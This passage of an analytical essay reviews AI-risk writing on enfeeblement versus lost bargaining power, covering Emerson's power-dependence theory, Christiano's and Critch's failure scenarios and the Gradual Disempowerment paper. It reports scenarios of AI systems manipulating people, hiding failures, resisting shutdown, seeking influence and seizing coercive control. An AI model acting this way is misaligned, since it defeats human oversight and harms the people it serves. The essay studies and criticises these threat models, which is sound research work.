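# From lost skills to lost bargaining power: how writing on gradual disempowerment recasts human enfeeblement

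## Losing skill and losing bargaining power are different things

Human enfeeblement, one of the older worries about artificial intelligence, means that people become mentally or physically less capable because machines do things for them. More recent writing emphasizes the loss of bargaining power. Companies, governments and other institutions serve people partly because they need them, and may stop serving them once AI does the work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue this at length in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They do not present the paper as a theory of enfeeblement, and reading the literature as a move from one worry to the other is an interpretation. The two losses are easy to confuse, but people can suffer either without the other.

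### Enfeeblement

The idea of a pampered and helpless humanity goes back at least to E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops". The computer scientist Stuart Russell revived it in 2019 with his image of "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines", which is the starting point for Rousse's *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026). Rousse thinks the danger goes beyond lost know-how to a loss of the capacity to care about anything. Most definitions are simpler. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger list enfeeblement as one of several types of risk, and use the term for people growing weaker in body or mind through AI's assistance or interference. They suggest watching for it with measures such as attention span, numeracy and working memory. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds the ability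 to recognise when a machine's advice is inappropriate, which is harder to test.

All of these are facts about people that an examiner could in principle discover by giving one person a written test.

In writing on AI risk, enfeeblement usually comes near the end of a longer story. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) starts with competition between companies. It argues that a firm that keeps its human staff will lose to one that uses AI, just as a clothing company with manual looms would lose to one with industrial looms. Mass unemployment follows, and individuals come to depend on whoever owns the AI systems. Even if someone provides for the unemployed, society's problems grow more complex and move faster, people give up more functions to AI out of convenience, and the only feasible way to cope is to rely on AI still more heavily. Eventually machines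 do nearly all intellectual work and then physical work too. With little reason to learn anything, people lose their know-how and their understanding of how civilization works, and humanity is "no longer in effective control".

Hendrycks and his co-authors open the passage by claiming that conceding power to AIs "could lead to human enfeeblement", which puts the loss of power before the weakness. Yet the passage ends with the loss of effective control, as though the weakness had caused it. It mixes two reasons why such people might be powerless. They may no longer know how to run things, or those who do run things may have no reason to listen to them. The comparison with looms fits the second reason better, since a hand weaver who loses out to a factory still knows how to weave.

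### Leverage and participation

Leverage is the influence a group has because others would lose something if it withdrew its work, money, obedience or attention. The sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, worked out the underlying theory. He objected to the habit of calling a person or a group "powerful" without saying over whom. In his account power belongs to the relation between two actors, and neither of them carries it about as a trait. His premise is an equation:

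P(A over B) = D(B on A)

In Emerson's account, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. He defines power as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries. B's dependence rises with how much B cares about the goals that A can help or hinder. It falls as B finds other ways to reach those goals, after allowing for their drawbacks. Emerson claimed only that dependence moves in these directions and left the exact function for research to determine. B's power over A likewise equals A's dependence on B, and any difference between the two gives the more powerful side an advantage.

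In one of Emerson's examples, two children, A and B, are each other's only playmates, equally keen on playing together and equally good at it. A third child, C, moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with A but not with B. Emerson predicts that A will slowly come to dominate B, because A now has someone else to play with. B still plays as well as ever, but has lost power because of a friendship B had no part in.

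Emerson deliberately left personal skills out of the general theory because a skill that matters a great deal in one relation may not matter in the next. He reasoned similarly about occupations, suggesting that society may rank physicists above plumbers more because physicists are harder to replace than because their work is important.

Participation is the work, thought, spending, compliance and transmission of ideas that an institution needs from people in order to run. Kulveit and his co-authors give the example of a cup of coffee, which depends on the participation of farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, as well as customers who want it and can pay for it. Whether these people have leverage depends on what happens when they stop. A café can replace one barista who walks out, but it cannot replace all the baristas in a city if they bargain as a single actor.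 Emerson accordingly counted the collectivization of labour among the ways in which a weaker party can restore the balance of power.

### What a cheap replacement does

Workers can lose most of their bargaining power without losing any skill if it becomes much cheaper to replace them. Suppose a firm's staff together produce goods worth 100 a day and threaten to leave. The firm can do without them and lose the 100, or pay for a machine that does the same work. It will choose whichever costs less, so the most the staff can win is the smaller of the value of what they produce and the cost of replacing them.

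| Value of staff's daily output | Daily cost of replacing them | Most they can win by threatening to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 100 |
| 100 | 40 | 40 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 |
| 70 | 300 | 70 |

The first three rows describe the same people with the same abilities. Their bargaining ceiling drops by 95 percent between the first row and the third, entirely because of the price of a machine. The last row shows enfeeblement. The staff have become worse at their jobs, but no cheap replacement exists, and their ceiling drops by 30 percent.

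The staff's bargaining position gives little early warning of its decline. It stays the same while the machine's cost falls from 300 to 100, then falls one for one with that cost below 100. Training is of limited help by then. Once the machine costs 40, staff who learned to produce 130 could still win only 40 if the machine could match them at the same cost. To win more, they would need to learn something it could not do.

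These figures are upper limits, and what the staff would get also depends on their own position. If they badly need the job and have nowhere else to go, the firm has power over them too, and they may settle for far less. The example also assumes that they leave together and that the firm is free to replace them. A law against replacing them would raise the cost of doing so, whatever the price of the machine.

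### Skill and leverage in four combinations

Samsung's memory-chip workers had both skill and leverage in May 2026. Nearly 48,000 Samsung employees, most of them in the memory division, planned to strike for 18 days, according to Engadget's *Samsung union suspends strike after reaching tentative deal on bonuses*. South Korea's prime minister had said direct losses could reach 1 trillion won, and the total damage could have reached 100 trillion won if Samsung had to scrap chips already in production. Within hours of the strike announcement, talks resumed with the labour minister mediating. Samsung agreed to remove a cap on bonuses and set aside 10.5 percent of annual operating profit for its employees, less than the 15 percent the union wanted. The workers also had alternatives, and some had already left for SK Hynix, a rival that paid better.

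Some memory workers at Samsung could expect payouts of up to 600 million won, while workers in other parts of the company might get closer to 6 million (Jacobs, *Samsung averts strike with $340,000 bonuses for semiconductor workers*). A hundredfold gap within one company is hard to explain by skill. It fits much better with where the profits were, at a time when memory chips were scarce and AI data centres wanted them. The workers' leverage was not secure either. The largest union reportedly lost its majority status within weeks, after a sharp fall in membership (Fan, 2026, *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks*). By July, unions in the car and heavy industries were making similar demands. *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (The Straits Times, 2026) lists protection of jobs against AI among them, so those workers are trying to use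 their current leverage to guard against losing it.

English handloom weavers lost bargaining power even though they kept their skill. They gained at first from mechanized spinning, which made yarn cheap, according to Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026). Then the power loom displaced them and created relatively few factory jobs in return. *Learning From Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) finds that cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, even as cotton textiles became one of the largest sectors of the British economy. The Wire's *What happens to the weavers* puts the average weekly pay of handloom workers at 240 pence in 1806 and less than 100 by 1820. These are nominal wages, so they don't account for changes in prices, and they can't separate the effect of the loom from other pressures on the trade. Still, a loss of weaving skill is not a plausible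 explanation for the fall.

People often have bargaining power without skill. Most people who buy coffee could not grow, roast or ship it, but the companies that do these things still need their money. Kulveit and his co-authors put consumer spending at around 70 percent of US GDP. A single customer has almost no influence over a large company, but many customers can have some if they boycott it. Voters are in a similar position, because their ballots count the same whether or not they could run a ministry.

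People do seem to need some minimum competence to use power of this kind. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) describes citizens who have lost all capacity to understand, criticise or replace their representatives, and calls such a democracy "democratic only in name". These citizens would still have the vote but would not know how to use it.

Workers who tended machines in the early cotton mills had little skill or bargaining power. The Wire notes that their wages were low and did not grow in the early 1800s, and Acemoglu and Johnson describe unhealthy factories with close surveillance and little autonomy. The work required less of the craft knowledge that had once protected weavers. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026), which draws on a Marxist tradition in the study of work, explains that skilled workers were difficult to replace because they had knowledge that managers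 could not get at. When employers built that knowledge into machines, workers lost their monopoly on it and the bargaining power it had given them.

In that account, workers lose leverage because their jobs no longer require their skill. A weaver who took work in a mill still knew how to weave. Enfeeblement proper comes later, when nobody has a reason to teach the craft to the next generation. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe this second direction of causation, in which people whose work nobody wants stop acquiring skills. Both processes could operate at once, each loss feeding the other, and after a while it might be hard to tell which came first.

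The difference between losing skill and losing bargaining power affects a few hundred thousand livelihoods in a single trade, but across all of humanity it affects what kind of catastrophe to expect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and materially prosperous but permanently lose influence over civilization's direction. Handing decisions to AI becomes this kind of disaster only if people permanently lose the ways of changing their minds that they normally keep when they delegate. Capable, well-educated people might lose their influence because no institution needed anything from them, or people might hold every formal power but have forgotten how to use it. Which of the two losses would make AI dangerous to humanity as a whole, and does one cause the other?

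## How Christiano and Critch moved the worry from people to institutions

In 2019 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a catastrophe in which people keep their abilities and, for a long time, their votes and their property. Andrew Critch, who wrote ARCHES with David Krueger, later described an economy that no longer depends on people at all. Both men start with why companies, police forces and legislatures might stop serving people once AI runs them, and they discuss the condition of human minds and bodies only later, if at all.

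### Outmatched by machines

The argument in the first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) depends on how easily people can measure a goal. Suppose a campaigner wants Bob to vote for Alice. The campaigner can try many ways of persuading him and keep whichever works, or build a model of Bob's behaviour and search it for actions that lead to the vote. Now suppose a friend wants to help Bob work out whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. The friend can't rely on trial and error, because no quick measurement shows whether the help has worked, so somebody has to understand the question.

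Christiano describes machine learning as trial and error on an enormous scale. He argues that it therefore helps much more with goals that are easy to measure over a short time than with other goals. It can reduce reported crime more easily than actual crime, and raise people's reported satisfaction more easily than it can help them live well. In another of his examples, which concerns power, a system might increase a person's wealth on paper without increasing their effective control over resources.

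Companies and governments would use such systems anyway, and have them pursue measurable proxies for what people want. Profit stands in for value to customers, and a low number of complaints stands in for safe streets. As the systems get better at hitting these targets, the targets become worse measures of what people wanted. Companies make their profits mostly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces suppress complaints and hide their own failures. Investors still own shares in ever more profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money has changed the world when it hasn't.

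For a while people notice these failures and repair them by choosing better proxies or banning the worst abuses. Eventually the repairs become too complicated for human reasoning, so people hand them over to trial and error too, guided by another measurable target, and the same kind of failure recurs in the repair work. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano calls this scenario "going out with a whimper" and thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really do get richer for a time.

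In this scenario, human reasoning grows weaker only by comparison with what machines can do. People might still score as well as their grandparents did on tests of numeracy and working memory. If Christiano is right about how quickly machines improve, more schooling would not help much.

The scenario does not fit the loss of leverage very well either, at least in its early stages. Companies still need customers' money and politicians still need votes, which is why they manipulate people. In Emerson's terms, the institutions still depend on people. But people can't use that dependence to influence the institutions, because they no longer understand what the institutions are doing or know whether they are getting what they want. A boycott, for example, is of little use to customers who can't tell which company has cheated them.

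Christiano was describing what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment, which means getting a single AI system to try to do what its user or owner wants. A system that really tried to help Bob decide would not produce this failure. Christiano added in the discussion under *What failure looks like* that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

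### Why people might not take control back

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that being outmatched by an agent need not leave a person worse off. He drew on the economics of agency, which studies what happens when one person relies on another to act for them. He pictures a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. In the passage quoted in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, he doubts that the child is worse off on average for choosing a smarter agent, and suspects the child does better as agents improve. Economists use agency rents to measure what the child loses when an agent serves them badly. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson think models of this kind could help to judge Christiano's scenario, provided they capture what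 matters in it.

Hanson's child understands very little and may still do well, so a lack of understanding alone does not ruin anyone. But something must be protecting the child, presumably courts, rival advisers and other adults who would notice a theft. Christiano's scenario removes most of that protection, because law enforcement and legislation go wrong in the same way as the companies. If an honest and competent court survived, Hanson's argument would be the stronger one.

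Other critics expected people to repair the damage. Carl Shulman, commenting on Christiano's post, thought a world halfway to failure would be unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and would reverse most of the manipulation they had suffered. Another reader expected AI to improve human reasoning as the machines advanced.

Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, gives five reasons why repair might come too late. Any company or government that gives up AI alone will lose ground to those that keep it. The people who profit will lobby against regulation. Proving that anything is wrong will be hard, because every available number will be going up while critics have only a vague sense that life could be better. Society will also depend on the systems. Clarke compares this to electricity, which people would be unlikely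 to give up even if research showed that it would make the distant future somewhat worse. Lastly, the AI systems may resist, since switching them off would lower the numbers they were built to raise.

Clarke treats lost skill as part of dependence. If most doctors and lawyers were AI systems, he expects society would close medical and law schools to save money, and after that nobody could take the work back. His precedent is communities that had farmed for several generations. They could not easily return to foraging, because they had too many people to feed and had probably forgotten some of what foragers knew. In this account, deskilling makes the loss of control much harder to reverse but does not cause it.

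Clarke's closest historical parallel is the colonization of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. British traders offered guns and metal tools for land, and each tribe had good reason to accept, because rivals with guns devastated tribes without them in the Musket Wars. In 1848 the British bought more than 30 percent of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. More settlers came, and once they were established, the British broke agreements about land use, confiscated more land and went to war. By 1872 they had substantial influence over the country's future. The tribes lost their influence through trades that had at first made them better off, and a decline in Māori skill would not explain that loss well.

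The parallel is good evidence that a gradual loss can become permanent. It is weaker evidence that this can happen peacefully, because the British began with trade but finished with confiscation and war. Shulman's main complaint about *What failure looks like* was that its wording misled readers into imagining a takeover without robot armies, and a Vox journalist had indeed summarized the first scenario as "human irrelevance". Shulman argued that AI ends up controlling the means of coercive force whatever the route, and that readers understand the outcome better if they know this.

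Christiano agreed about the second part of his post, in which AI systems seek influence for its own sake, and said he had meant control of the military as a central example of influence. He did not think robot armies were a short-term concern in the first part. He thought developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people, for instance by having them take actions likely to lead to videos that people rate as acceptable. The videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong. He thought the mistakes that mattered would be long past by the time robot armies were killing everyone. He also conceded that the slow phase might seem short to an onlooker, and that a robot takeover might follow, perhaps within about a year.

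That concession makes a large difference to enfeeblement, because a society forgets how to practise medicine only after a generation has grown up without learning it. If the whole sequence takes about a year, people would lose control while the last human doctors were still in their prime, and deskilling would play little part. Shulman's point limits what leverage can do, because a strike or boycott puts little pressure on an institution that can take what it wants by force.

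### One cause, two dangers

Critch and Krueger separated the two worries more clearly than Christiano had. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* sets out several "hazardous social conditions", which would make an AI catastrophe more likely without destroying humanity directly. Two of these are the economic displacement of humans (Type 2b) and human enfeeblement (Type 2c).

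In Type 2b, most people "have no power to bid for the continued preservation of the human species". The scenario begins when idealistic people set up autonomous corporations to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more transparent or efficient. Later, such corporations move into mining, oil drilling and forestry, and can supply one another with raw materials. Eventually, machines carry out most trade and consumption. Critch and Krueger think that many people would find this bleak, but that it would not yet threaten human survival.

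The threat comes when some combination of these corporations can sustain and expand an economy entirely without people. Humanity would then "lose its trade leverage for influencing their activities". Emerson's equation gives the same result, since people's power over the corporations falls to zero if the corporations' dependence on people does. Critch and Krueger credit Alan Turing with arguing in 1951 that machines could collectively reach such a position.

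Such an economy could kill people without anyone, human or machine, intending it. Humans can live only in a narrow range of conditions, and the corporations would use up resources and give off waste. To keep people alive, the leading corporations would have to coordinate to provide, or at least permit, something like welfare payments and environmental protection. Critch and Krueger add that the corporations would need to do this "for reasons not driven by the humans' economic output". Much of the later debate about leverage is about whether any such reasons would hold. People would also have no obvious person to appeal to, because no single person or company would have decided to build the machine economy.

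Type 2c can begin with the same event, machines taking over most or all human labour. Enfeebled people and their institutions may then make worse decisions and mismanage hazardous technologies inherited from earlier generations. They might fail to notice that an AI system has become too powerful to stop, or accidentally release such a system. Critch and Krueger think other threats to human survival could also grow, including some unrelated to AI.

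In Type 2c, a weakened population is dangerous because it still controls the technology and can mismanage it. In Type 2b, people may be as capable as ever, but they no longer make the decisions that matter. A society could suffer one after the other, but it would be hard to suffer both in full at once, because people who have lost all influence can no longer do much damage by misjudgement.

Critch and Krueger also propose different remedies for the two dangers. They suggest tests of ability to guard against enfeeblement, but these would give no warning of displacement. For displacement, they want ways of coordinating that keep both humans and human-aligned AI systems economically relevant. They don't estimate how likely either danger is, and in discussing displacement they leave open how likely a fully self-sufficient machine economy is.

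### The production web

Critch tried to make that economy easier to picture in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), which lists Type 2b among its forerunners. The main story begins with several firms selling a "management assistant", software that studies a company's cash flow, workflows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their job, including some of the conflict resolution. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly every company adopts it.

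The most automated companies negotiate and deliver faster than the others, and they begin to trade mainly among themselves. They include suppliers of materials, builders, utilities and manufacturers whose robots can make almost anything. Together they form what Critch calls a production web, which can keep running without outside input. One of the companies develops an assistant for software engineers that can upgrade the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

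People outside the web enjoy a flood of cheap goods but lose sight of what the companies are doing. The companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". A lawsuit doesn't help, because competition law is concerned with whether consumers are worse off, and they are doing very well. By the time everybody agrees that something is wrong, the companies' facilities are well defended and people's basic needs depend on them. The companies no longer have any reason to appease anyone, and they gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need but machines don't.

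The retirement packages and the cheap goods suggest that people still have some leverage in the middle of the story. Critch makes this plainer in a faster version, where software organizations that run themselves take over much of the economy in about a year. One of them builds free houses, 10,000 a day at first and 100,000 a day by the end of the first year. Homeowners, whose property is losing value, receive free cars, yachts and sometimes new houses so that they won't seek regulation to stop it. They receive these gifts because they can still obstruct the system, and the gifts last only as long as they can. The danger is that people mistake the gifts for proof that the system serves them.

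Loss of skill plays little part in these scenarios. The managers and engineers lose their jobs because software does the work faster and more cheaply, and they are as capable as ever when they retire. The public does lose its understanding of the economy, but this matters mainly because it delays any response until people have no leverage left.

Critch makes a larger point about blame by calling the story an example of a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same outcome whichever agent plays which part. His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and that friend catches up. Whoever is in front chooses the way, and someone else may be in front five minutes later. Persuading the whole group not to go may be easier than keeping one friend away.

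To show that the production web works like this, Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep up with the companies, and regulators demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and why. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow or lose importance. Some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but that would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Each version ends the same way, because competition to produce more eliminates whatever is slow, including people.

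If this is right, making one company's AI safe or shutting one company down would not be enough, since a rival would take over its part. Critch wants developers to give each system a strong aversion to sidelining or killing people, and societies to reduce the pressure to compete to a tolerable level, though he admits that nobody has worked out what that level is. He does not think every process of this kind is harmful. He endorses a proposal for private regulators to compete at controlling AI risks, and hopes this process would be as hard to derail as the harmful ones.

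The argument is stronger on the early steps than on the late ones. Competition explains well why each company automates, but not why automated companies could ever do without human suppliers, customers and officials altogether, as they must for the story to end in extinction. Critch also assumes that governments eventually fall behind and says that it doesn't matter how or when, but the story fails if a government keeps up.

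It is also unclear how much competition alone contributes to the outcome. The companies in the production web have opaque objectives, left over from the training of the early software, that turn out to conflict with human survival. In 2021, Christiano and Critch disagreed about whether the outcome would be the same if every company's AI faithfully served its owners. Critch restated the production web two years later in a taxonomy of AI risks that he wrote with Stuart Russell.

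### Critch's forecast and his remedy

By October 2024 Critch was calling the process industrial dehumanization and had put numbers on it. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* he gives a 35 percent chance that humanity loses control of one of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems and dies out as a result. He adds a further 50 percent chance that people keep control at that stage but gradually cede the Earth to AGI afterwards, and die out from pollution, lack of resources, war or some mixture of these. He dates four fifths of that second risk to between 2030 and 2040, with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050. (Four fifths of 50 is 40, though the post prints 44.)

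Together the two risks come to 85 percent. The gradual risk applies only to the 65 percent of futures that escape the first, and Critch expects about three in four of those to end in extinction anyway. These figures are his own judgements, and he does not derive them from a model or data. Christiano has similar concerns but was far more optimistic in 2019, when his median expectation was that people would avoid catastrophe.

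The explanation also changed. In 2021 the outcome did not depend on what any particular person wanted, but in 2024 Critch expects extinction because a significant and increasingly powerful fraction of people will be "okay with that", meaning they would accept machines as humanity's successors. These people still have their skills and leverage, but they don't use their leverage to keep humanity going. Tests of ability and measures of bargaining power would not reveal this.

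Critch wants to make sure that powerful businesses go on needing living people. A healthcare company loses its customers if they die, so it has a commercial interest in policies that keep them alive and well. He hopes that if enough such industries take a good share of the gains from AI over the next five years or so, they can lobby for humans as other industries lobby for themselves. He calls this "regulatory capture on the part of humanity". He has a stake in the idea, since MATS, a research training programme, lists him as chief executive and co-founder of a company that trades as HealthcareAgents. For a fee, the company gathers patients' medical records, researches their questions and helps them prepare for appointments.

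One reader of Critch's 2024 post asked how humans could keep up regulatory capture with no economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch replied that they couldn't, and that almost by definition they must keep some power over machines to survive. He was drawn to healthcare because people still have influence there as its final customers. Another reader pointed out that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. On that view, people would lack policies to prevent extinction and agreement that it was coming, which is closer to Christiano's worry about understanding than to Critch's about leverage.

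A third reader doubted that industries devoted to humans could stay large enough to matter, because machines can multiply much faster than people. The plan also has an earlier problem, which is that healthcare companies need patients who can pay. Most patients pay from wages, or through insurance and taxes that wages support. If the rest of the economy stops employing them, the money has to come from somewhere else.

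## The argument of the 2025 gradual disempowerment paper

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if wages disappeared and the state taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, people would still lack bargaining power, because the government supporting them would no longer depend on them. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud published the paper in January 2025. A version appeared in July at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Krueger also co-wrote ARCHES, and the 2025 paper applies a similar argument about lost leverage to culture and states as well as the economy.

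### The six claims

The paper builds its argument from six claims, the last of which is the conclusion. In paraphrase:

1. The economy, culture and states broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. This has two causes. People steer these systems deliberately, and the systems need human labour and thought in order to run.
3. If the systems come to need less human labour and thought, both causes weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
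4. The systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all go wrong, especially together, people will probably lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

The authors would count this last outcome as an existential catastrophe.

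The claim about bad incentives does not depend on leverage. A company that profits by manipulating its customers could do more of it with AI, even if it needed those customers as much as ever. This resembles Christiano's worry about institutions that chase measurable targets. The rest of the argument is about leverage, and most of it is cautiously worded. Systems "might drift", and one failure can aggravate another. Showing that each step may happen does not show that the final outcome is likely, so the conclusion needs more support.

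A forum essay, *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts most of the model but disputes its starting point. It finds no support in the paper for the claim that today's systems are "fairly aligned" with human preferences, and notes that the paper softens this claim in a footnote, where the authors say they don't consider these systems just or think they satisfy people's preferences entirely. The essay's author is a self-described newcomer to the field, but the evidence comes from established political science. A 2014 study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page of 1,779 US policy questions between 1981 and 2002 found that when a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organized interests, the majority generally lost.

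The finding weakens the paper's argument less than it first appears to, because the argument depends only on there being some degree of alignment that people could lose. If American voters had so little direct say, something else must have made policy tolerable for most of them. Elites may often have wanted the same things as everyone else, or the state may have looked after people because it needed them as workers and taxpayers. If the state did so out of need, losing that need would be more serious than the paper's opening claim suggests.

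### Explicit control and implicit alignment

Explicit control means deliberately steering institutions, for example by voting, striking, boycotting or regulating. Implicit alignment is the tendency of institutions to serve human interests because they depend on human participation. A government that depends on taxes from a productive workforce, for example, has a reason to keep people healthy and educated, whether or not anyone campaigns for it.

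Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook implicit alignment because "we have never seen its absence". This also makes it hard to measure, since nobody can compare a society that needs its people with one that doesn't need them at all. The evidence must come from partial cases, such as states that rely on oil revenue.

Strikes and boycotts are deliberate, but they too work only because institutions need human participation. Automation would therefore weaken them even if the law still protected them.

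Voting is harder to fit into the argument, since a ballot counts the same whatever the voter's job. But somebody has to carry out what voters decide. In the comments on the paper's summary on the forum LessWrong, a co-author made the related point that a bureaucracy run by people can do only what they can think of and are willing to do. If AI systems replace the staff, an unpopular order no longer needs the consent of thousands of clerks and police officers.

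A LessWrong reader objected that power has long been moving from people to bureaucracies and corporations. The reader argued that people have benefited from these systems even though the systems were poorly aligned with them, and that AI would continue the trend. Only the last step, when the remaining people stop taking part in decisions, would be new, and the reader considered it an ordinary failure to align AI. Another participant replied that bureaucracies have always had to keep some humans happy and healthy enough to run them, and that AI removes this need.

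The difference raised in the reply is real but modest. An institution that needs only its own staff can treat everyone else badly, and many have. Implicit alignment protects people only while an institution needs their participation, so it has never protected everyone equally.

### What the argument does not need

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that the danger exists "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI systems. A company's AI could do what the company wants and still contribute to human disempowerment by replacing staff and lobbying for looser rules. The paper concludes that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this. Critics have disputed that claim more than any other in the paper.

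The argument also works without a sudden jump in capability, as long as AI becomes better or cheaper than people at one job after another. It does need time, though. On LessWrong, one author described the paper as mostly about a sustained period of technological unemployment without breakthroughs in alignment or cooperation. He agreed that a good objection would be that events are likely to move faster than that.

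The paper separates gradual loss from sudden takeover more sharply than some of its material supports. It cites Christiano's 2019 post as an argument against sudden disempowerment. A reader pointed out that the post includes a sudden scenario and mainly argues against the idea that AI will become powerful before anyone notices. A co-author conceded that the relationship between gradual disempowerment and takeover "isn't very fleshed-out in the paper". He is interested in the gradual process partly because he thinks it makes a takeover more likely.

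The argument also does not depend on a decline in human skill, because people lose influence when machines become more competitive. The word "enfeeblement" does not appear in the abstract of the ICML version or the executive summary of the full paper.

Loss of capability does enter the argument in the paper's discussion of the state, where laws may become too complicated for people to follow. The laws would exceed people's abilities even though those abilities had not declined, much as human reasoning fell behind in Christiano's scenario. Few people can follow the whole tax code today, but they can hire an accountant who does. If only machines could follow the laws, citizens would have no human expert to ask and could not easily tell whether a machine's explanation was honest.

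A later paper by Subramanyam Sahoo, *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment* (2026), gives lost ability a larger part, as one of the causes of lost power. As *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* describes it, people's slowness leads institutions to delegate more to AI, and human capacity then atrophies, which makes resistance steadily harder. According to the essay, the decline began before the delegation did. It reports that the share of US adults in the lowest band of literacy, Level 1 and below, rose from 19 percent in 2017 to 28 percent in 2023. The essay acknowledges that literacy is not the same as a society's ability to understand its problems. The figures can't show that reading less well makes people weaker citizens, but they do make it harder to assume that people will notice in time.

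### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Relative disempowerment means that people lose their share of influence over what happens but stay well off. Disempowerment becomes absolute when they can no longer secure even their basic needs or freedoms. Relative disempowerment can happen without absolute disempowerment because an economy can grow while people's share of it shrinks.

Suppose households receive 60 out of an economy of 100. AI makes the economy ten times larger, and their share falls from 60 percent to 10. They now receive 100, so they are two-thirds richer than before, but household demand drives only 10 percent of spending. If their share had fallen to 3 percent, they would receive 30, half of what they had before.

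*Gradual Disempowerment* says that a declining labour share will reduce household consumption power unless redistribution changes on an unprecedented scale. One reader pointed out that this is true only if the share falls faster than the economy grows. The reader thought the argument still held in relative terms, because people would account for a smaller fraction of total spending.

The value of money also depends on what it can buy. One participant in the LessWrong discussion said that the energy and land needed to support one person could soon produce much more value if used for AI. If demand from AI drove up the price of land and energy, households with 100 to spend could be worse off than they once were with 60.

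How far this could go is disputed. Another participant estimated that feeding all of humanity would cost around 1 percent of world output, and expected that share to fall as output grew. The reply was that keeping people as comfortable as they are today would take closer to the whole of present output. Both estimates are rough. If the food estimate is right, a rich automated economy could keep everyone alive at little cost. Mass starvation would then require that nobody who controlled resources was willing to pay even that, or that industry had ruined the land and water people need. Kulveit and colleagues emphasize the larger figure, arguing that human flourishing takes substantial resources in global terms and that extinction is therefore plausible.

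Readers who accept much of the paper still disagree about this last stage. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treats the process as the baseline even if AI faithfully serves its users and developers, and thinks people are unlikely to survive it for long. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of that post agrees that there is a problem but does not think it threatens humanity's existence by itself. Relative disempowerment would still leave people exposed, because their comfort would depend on decisions that could change and that they could no longer influence.

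### Why one system may not rescue another

People have often used one system to correct another. Voters have passed labour laws to restrain employers, for example, and newspapers have exposed corrupt governments. Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why this might stop working.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that the influence systems have on one another doesn't inherently favor human values. Voters can use the state to regulate companies, but companies can also use their profits to shape the state, and money has the same effect whoever spends it. As people's share of economic power falls, more of the money that reaches politics will come from companies with an interest in replacing them. Those companies would also want public approval and would have more to spend on winning it.

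*Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that the same incentives act everywhere. A ministry, a film studio and a bank would all adopt AI because it was faster or cheaper than their staff, and each would fall behind if it refused. A healthy state could in principle rescue a failing economy, but the state would be automating at the same time and for the same reasons.

If people lose their economic power and rely on the state to make up for it, the state has to be more trustworthy than before, because people would have less to fall back on if it failed.

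This makes repair harder, but it doesn't show that repair must fail. If influence between systems is neutral, a state that still serves its people can push the economy back towards them. The outcome depends on whether the state loses its own alignment faster than it can correct the economy, and "Gradual Disempowerment" doesn't estimate either speed.

### Living on redistributed profits

The redistribution case shows how fixing one problem can shift the burden elsewhere. In this case, AI does most of the work, so wages shrink and profits go to the companies that own the machines. The state taxes those profits and pays every household an income. People can afford to shop again, and the policy has worked by the usual measures of poverty.

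It has also changed who depends on whom. The table below uses invented figures. A household first earns 100, pays 30 in tax and receives 10 in benefits, then stops working and lives entirely on a transfer.

| Household's situation | Income after tax and benefits | State's loss if the household withdraws its work and taxes | Household's loss if the state stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 80 | 30 | 10 |
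| Living on a transfer | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Living on a doubled transfer | 160 | 0 | 160 |

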